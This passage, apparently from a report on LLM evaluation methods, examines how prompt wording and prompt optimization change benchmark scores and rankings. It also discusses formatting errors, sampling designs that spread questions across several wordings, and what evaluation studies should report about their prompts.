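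The median rank correlation between two wordings was 0.75, and only two of 30 comparisons reached 0.9. A model's score typically differed by 1.2 points between wordings, while the ten models' overall scores ranged from 3.3 to 6.6. Some of that difference is random, because each model wrote only ten descriptions per wording. Judging by how much the descriptions varied under the original prompt, chance alone would produce a typical difference of about half a point. The rest suggests that wording still matters for current models, at least for requests as open-ended as this one. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen respond by averaging scores across six prompts and advising testers to keep the exact wording.

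Better prompts don't help every current model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) applied six prompt optimization methods to several models on 559 chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 but overtook both after optimization, although it cost about a tenth as much to run with the original prompt. None of the six methods improved GPT-5.6's average score. A tester who used only the original prompt would have ranked Gemini too low. The paper's count of models that improved is probably slightly too high, because a model with no real improvement would still pass at least one of six significance tests at the 5% level about a quarter of the time, if the tests are independent.

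Neither experiment involved a structured task. The closest evidence on structured tasks for recent models is Patel and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 10 points higher when it called tools as Python functions. Formatting errors, one source of sensitivity to the prompt, have become less of a problem for the strongest models. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test on laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models gave no misformatted answers in 1,490 attempts each. GLM 5.2 gave 181 (12.1%), all of which scored zero. Wording that affects only how well a model follows the format should therefore matter little for Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, but still matter for models like GLM 5.2.

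### The cost of a spread

Measuring the full spread of scores across prompts takes many runs. Brittlebench tests 15 changes, so it runs every question 16 times, and the study took more than 1,800 runs. A tester who only wants a fair average can get one in a single run by randomly assigning each question one of several wordings. Every model should get the same pairs of question and wording, so that luck in the assignment affects them all alike.

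Suppose a test's 1,000 questions are divided evenly among ten wordings, and a model gets about 70% right. The average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, as it would with a single prompt. Each wording covers only 100 questions, so its score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a wording that breaks the model's output format, but not one that lowers accuracy by three points. The method also can't show whether another wording would have changed the result on a given question, so it doesn't allow the variance split. For that, a tester could run all ten wordings on a random tenth of the questions. This would nearly double the number of model calls, whereas running all ten on every question would multiply it by ten.

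Ulurmak and Kurban want studies to publish the prompt template and the generation settings, both of which NAAIMES also asks for, along with the order of the questions or options, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. Readers need the number of variants to tell whether a developer picked the best score from many prompts. A score of 83% from the only prompt a developer tried is better evidence than the same score from the best of 40.
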